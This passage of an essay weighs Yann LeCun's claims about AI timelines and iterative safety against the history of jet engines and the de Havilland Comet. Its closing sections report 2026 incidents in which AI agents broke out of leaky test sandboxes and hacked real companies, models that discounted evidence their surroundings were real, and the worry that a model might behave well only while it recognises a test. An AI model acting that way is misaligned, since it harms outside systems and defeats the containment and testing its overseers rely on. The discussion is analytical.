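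LeCun also hasn't moved the year in his analogy forward. He wrote 1920 in the spring of 2023 and again in June 2026, when a consistent calendar would have reached 1923. Three years matter little in 1920 but more around 1930, when Whittle filed his turbojet patent. The first jet flew nine years later. If AI took as long to get from design to machine, anyone who expects human-level AI within nine years should think the design already exists. In March 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take "at least a decade", which was just outside that limit. By December 2026, the earliest date he had allowed was a little over seven years away, so even his own forecast now allows for the design to exist already.

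AI need not follow the jet engine's timetable, and these calculations rely on uncertain forecasts. Still, they show that 1925 is a debatable estimate, even for someone who shares LeCun's view of the technology.

### Proofs, programs and new ideas

Better evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach early on, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that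 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

This makes it hard to maintain that such systems can't reason or plan, at least in mathematics. LeCun had already allowed for such results when he said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of the same visit, reports his explanation that these fields involve predictable sequences and most of the real world does not.

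Predictability cannot be the whole explanation, because no existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to predict. LeCun gave Manyika a better explanation, which is that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own work without waiting for a person. This would explain why progress has been so fast in programming and mathematics in particular. It also makes the exception wider than it sounds, because computers can check many other things, such as whether a break-in worked or whether a change to an AI system raised its score.

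Companies build AI largely out of mathematics and software, so the exceptions matter to LeCun's timetable. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

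A result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), favours LeCun. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. A computer could measure success here too, so automatic checking was evidently not enough for the models to match the human method. One difference may be that checking a line of proof is cheap, while testing a training method requires an expensive experiment.

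These findings are compatible, because models can speed up research whose goals people have specified and still be poor at coming up with new ideas. LeCun says AI needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs, so the Epoch AI result bears more directly on his premise, although it covers only one method and a few models.

But people could supply the breakthroughs while AI does most of the remaining work. LeCun expects something like this, and told Manyika that AI would serve scientists as "a staff of diligent research assistants". LLMs could then bring a working design closer without being one, like the better alloys that Whittle's engine needed.

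### Robots and cars

LeCun's case is strongest in the physical world. In Seoul he pointed out that nobody has a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a level-5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while Waymo, which has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, does so only in areas it has prepared for.

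Machines have made some progress here by both routes. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, using a system built on a model of language and images. Two months later, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses. After training on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up an object and put it down. In July 2026, according to Dina, LeCun said that AMI's video models can spot physically impossible events. He said babies can do something similar at about ten months, when a helium balloon that doesn't fall fascinates them.

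None of this comes close to what a cat can do, and robots remain the best evidence that something important is missing. However, success by LeCun's own route would undermine his second premise as much as success with LLMs would. He told Fridman that he saw "a path towards potentially human-level intelligence", and a credible plan is one of the criteria in his test. He would presumably reply that his is still a research programme, with problems nobody has met yet, but the same was true of Whittle's design when he patented it.

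### What would change LeCun's mind?

In June 2026, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked LeCun what observation would change his mind. Griffiths had asked three years earlier what LeCun would have to see to become as concerned as Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun replied without naming an observation. He said that Hinton had come to think human-level AI was closer than he used to believe, and that he himself did not accept that an intelligent system would want to dominate.

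In interviews, LeCun mentions some possible milestones, such as the level-5 car, the untrained robot, the dishwasher and the cat. But he uses them to show what current AI lacks, and doesn't say that reaching them would make it time to work on safety. Some of his earlier examples have also weakened. The Decoder quotes his complaint that a system with 20,000 years' worth of reading still hasn't grasped that if A equals B, then B equals A, but models that write formal proofs use that rule all the time. In 2024 he said that LLMs "can't really reason", but by October 2026 he was making exceptions for mathematics and software.

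LeCun could answer Bensinger by choosing one of these tests in advance and saying what he would conclude from the result. Loading a dishwasher would be a good choice. If a robot running on an LLM could load an unfamiliar one after a single demonstration, it would have done something he says LLMs cannot lead to. But people who fear a machine that excels at research while still unable to do housework would say that test comes far too late.

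## Would AI become safe the way jet engines did?

LeCun's third premise is that engineers will make superintelligence safe by iterative refinement, learning from small failures before they deploy it widely. Aviation is one of the best examples of this method's success, and its history shows the conditions the method needs and the harm that can occur along the way.

### How jets became safe

Wartime jet engines wore out quickly. Mark Russell, reviewing Hermione Giffard's history *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, reports that the German Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after 25 hours, and that poor quality kept about a third of those built from entering service. The British Welland ran for 150 hours. Germany was desperately short of materials and designed the Jumo to be cheap and quick to make, so limited knowledge of jet engines explains only part of its short life.

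Civil engines lasted much longer. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of the rules for twin-engine airliners, records that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required an overhaul every 1,000 hours in 1958 and every 8,000 hours by 1968. Engines also became far less likely to stop in flight, according to SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff* (2025). Fatal accidents became rarer too. DeSantis gives a rate of one per 150,000 flights for the first two years of jet travel, apparently counting from when the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), gives one per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025.

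| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between engine overhauls | 25 (Jumo 004, wartime) | 8,000 (US limit, 1968) |
| Engine shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours | About 40 (1960s) | Fewer than 1 (current engines) |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | About 6.7 (first two jet years) | About 0.18 (2021–2025) |

These sources don't all count the same things, and the early figures are rough. DeSantis considers the first civil jet engines much more reliable than piston engines, but his figure for piston engines in 1952, one failure every 4,000 hours, is better than SKYbrary's rate for 1960s jets. The overall trend is not in doubt, and it has continued. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows the fatal accident rate falling by 60% between the decade to 2015 and the decade to 2025. Figures for single years are less reliable. Airbus'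 *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025, but leaves out a Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how engineers learned. On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the Comet entered service, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. The Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling. On 10 January 1954, another broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped flying Comets, and de Havilland modified them "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested" (quoted in the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*), but nobody considered metal fatigue in the cabin walls. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later a third Comet broke up near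 Naples, killing 21. The British authorities then withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and Comets didn't fly airline routes again for four years.

Investigators recovered most of the Elba wreck from the seabed. They put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a squarish window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples one 900.

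De Havilland's own test cabin had lasted 16,000 cycles. But the company had previously pumped that cabin up to twice its normal working pressure, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than it was in the cabins passengers flew in. In 1956, British rules began to require fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

LeCun told TIME that airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had resulted in thousands of passenger deaths. Boeing counts 30,434 people killed on board commercial jets since 1959, and another 1,282 killed outside the planes, not including accidents involving Soviet and Chinese aircraft. Engineers learned nothing new from many of those accidents, and the deaths are spread over almost a billion flights. Most people evidently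 think the benefits of air travel outweigh those deaths.

LeCun had already argued about this history with Elon Musk in April 2023, days after Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Draws Startling Parallel Between AI And Airplane Crashes* reports that LeCun asked why AI engineers should be more scared of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Musk answered that "airplanes used to crash frequently" until the FAA stopped manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. LeCun replied that "it took 50 years", and that nobody yet had even a blueprint for human-level AI.

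LeCun's figure is about right for the FAA, which began work in 1958, 55 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But Congress had been regulating aviation since 1926, so American passengers never flew on unregulated jets. Musk's explanation doesn't fit the Comet well either. The rules required de Havilland to test the cabin at 1.33 times its working pressure, and the company chose to test it at twice the working pressure. The cabin failed because neither the company nor the regulators knew enough about fatigue in pressurised cabins. Government helped by investigating the crashes, keeping the aircraft grounded and turning the lesson into a rule for other manufacturers.

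### Why trial and error worked

This was possible in aviation because failures were limited in size, investigators could find their causes, designs changed slowly, and someone could ground an unsafe aircraft.

The three Comet crashes killed 99 people. That was a disaster, but it left everyone else free to work out what had gone wrong. They had wreckage to examine and other Comets of the same design to test, and metal fatigue follows the same physics in a water tank as over the Mediterranean. (Even so, they needed three crashes, and the official explanation for the first is still the storm.)

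The rules for twin-engine airliners show how slowly aviation took on new risks. In 1953, the United States barred them from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, in case an engine failed. In 1977, the FAA allowed 75 minutes on some Caribbean routes, which had mild weather and many airports. When Boeing asked for a longer limit in 1980, the head of the FAA said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water. The agency asked manufacturers to collect data on engine reliability before it would change the rules. The first transatlantic flight under the new rules was in 1985, with 11 FAA staff on board watching the engine readings. In 2003, a Boeing 777 lost an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other one and landed safely in Hawaii.

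Regulators grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. They grounded the 787 because of two battery failures, before any 787 had crashed. Boeing and the airlines lost money as a result.

### Would AI arrive slowly enough?

LeCun expects AI to share these features, mainly because he thinks it will arrive gradually, starting with weak systems in sandboxes. He told Griffiths that superintelligence won't just emerge, because people will have to build it "really explicitly". 박 reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right, the first failures will be small, and there will be time to learn from them.

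He also expects builders to stop if they have to. In a 2023 post, he wrote that, at worst, people would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". He reasons that only people with bad intentions have any incentive to build a dangerous machine, and he thinks they will face a better-funded majority with more powerful AI.

LeCun's precedent is nuclear propulsion, including Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Orion was abandoned in large part because a 1963 treaty banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. People also gave up on nuclear cars, because ordinary engines were good enough. But navies have operated nuclear-powered submarines since the 1950s, because no other submarine could stay under water for so long, and this gave them an advantage over their rivals.

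AI companies are closer to the navies, since each fears falling behind. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposed LeCun in the Munk Debate, made a similar point to Griffiths. He said that thinkers had warned for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to code or teaching them to manipulate people, and that companies had done all three under commercial pressure.

Some AI would also be impossible to ground, because its maker cannot take back a model once the public has downloaded it. LeCun defends this kind of release. He told TIME that the printing press also helped people spread misinformation, and that the benefits of such technologies are so overwhelming that society might want to live with the risks. That is a reasonable position on today's models, but it gives up the ability to withdraw an unsafe design from use, which helped make aircraft safe.

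### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to trial and error is that the first serious failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody able to try again. This objection holds even if nobody skips the tests, so LeCun's picture of an untested jet full of passengers doesn't answer it. Engineers can safely test a weak system because it can't overpower them. But they need to know how a system behaves when it could overpower them, and they can't be certain of that without taking the risk.

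Aviation could learn from its fatal accidents because none of them threatened humanity's survival. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959. If each had carried a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe humanity could not recover from, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.999^645, or about 52%. LeCun would say the chance of such a catastrophe is zero for weak early AI systems, and he is surely right about most of them. But the chance rises as systems become more capable, so people would have to do most of their learning before it becomes significant.

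LeCun's best answer is that if progress is gradual, the first dangerous system will closely resemble the last safe one, so tests on one will predict the other's behavior well. The Comet shows the risk of relying on this too heavily. De Havilland's test cabin had the same design as the cabins in service and differed only in what engineers had done to it beforehand, yet it lasted more than five times as long as the in-service cabin tested in a water tank.

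A turbojet has no goals, and a cracked blade is just as weak on a test stand as in the air. De Havilland's test misled people by accident, and a single new rule corrected the mistake. AI adds a further difficulty, because a system that pursues a goal and can recognise a test might behave well until the test is over. Good results would then be weak evidence of safety. LeCun doubts that machines will have such goals unless people build them in. If he is wrong, building and testing AI won't reliably reveal the error.

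Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who worked on the 2017 backflip experiment, suggested in a 2023 comment that the dispute came down to two narrower questions, "how much warning we get in advance" and whether a company such as Meta would halt its work if it couldn't make AI safe. He considered the first question more important for technical experts to debate, because he thought most people outside the field already doubted LeCun's assurance that companies would stop.

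Christiano also distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. The second claim is a reason to measure the danger and to build institutions that can slow development. LeCun makes the second claim, so he ought to support such measurement and institutions, at least in some form.

Aviation has a mixed record of grounding aircraft after a crash. The Comet returned to service ten weeks after one broke up near Elba, before anyone knew the cause. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying after a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and regulators grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 more the following March. In both cases, experienced people misjudged a warning.

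### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had a chance to show how they respond to failures. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

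LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky sandboxes built by companies that don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint about cybersecurity that week, but saw the problem as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

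The incidents fit LeCun's account in important ways. The failures were limited, and the companies noticed them and found at least some of the causes. In Anthropic's four cases, the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration, which engineers can fix, had connected the models to the internet.

But LeCun's case for gradual safety relies on sandboxes, and several of the world's leading AI companies had failed to build one that worked. It is fair to call these failures preventable, but the Comet crashes were also preventable once people knew their cause.

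In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also judged the models' own behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This fits LeCun's description of agents doing what they were asked. Luke Muehlhauser told LeCun in 2016 that people feared a machine that does harm incidentally while pursuing an ordinary goal, and the models' behaviour is also close to that. A better sandbox would contain such a model but would not make it less reckless. The models' belief that they were in a test also seems to have affected their behaviour, a problem that does not arise when testing engines.

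After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

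This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that builders will stop. A company in a fierce race halted its most important work without waiting for a catastrophe, and came back with better safeguards. But it stopped for only 11 days, and in November it released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven days may have been enough to secure the containment, but were much less likely to be enough to discover why models behave recklessly when containment fails, and OpenAI's new measures mostly address containment. The pause shows that a company will stop for a problem it can fix quickly. For LeCun to be right, companies would also have to stop for a problem they can't yet fix, possibly for years, while their competitors carry on.

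That may soon be a practical question. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

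LeCun could say that this is how the process should work, with builders finding a danger in the laboratory and hesitating to release it. His critics could answer that the companies trained these models before they knew how to control them and that, as Anthropic itself said, keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. LeCun had also told Forlini that AI lab staff who belong to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. He may be right about some of them. But for builders to stop when they realise a system isn't safe, somebody has to take their warnings seriously, and LeCun hasn't said whose warning he would accept.
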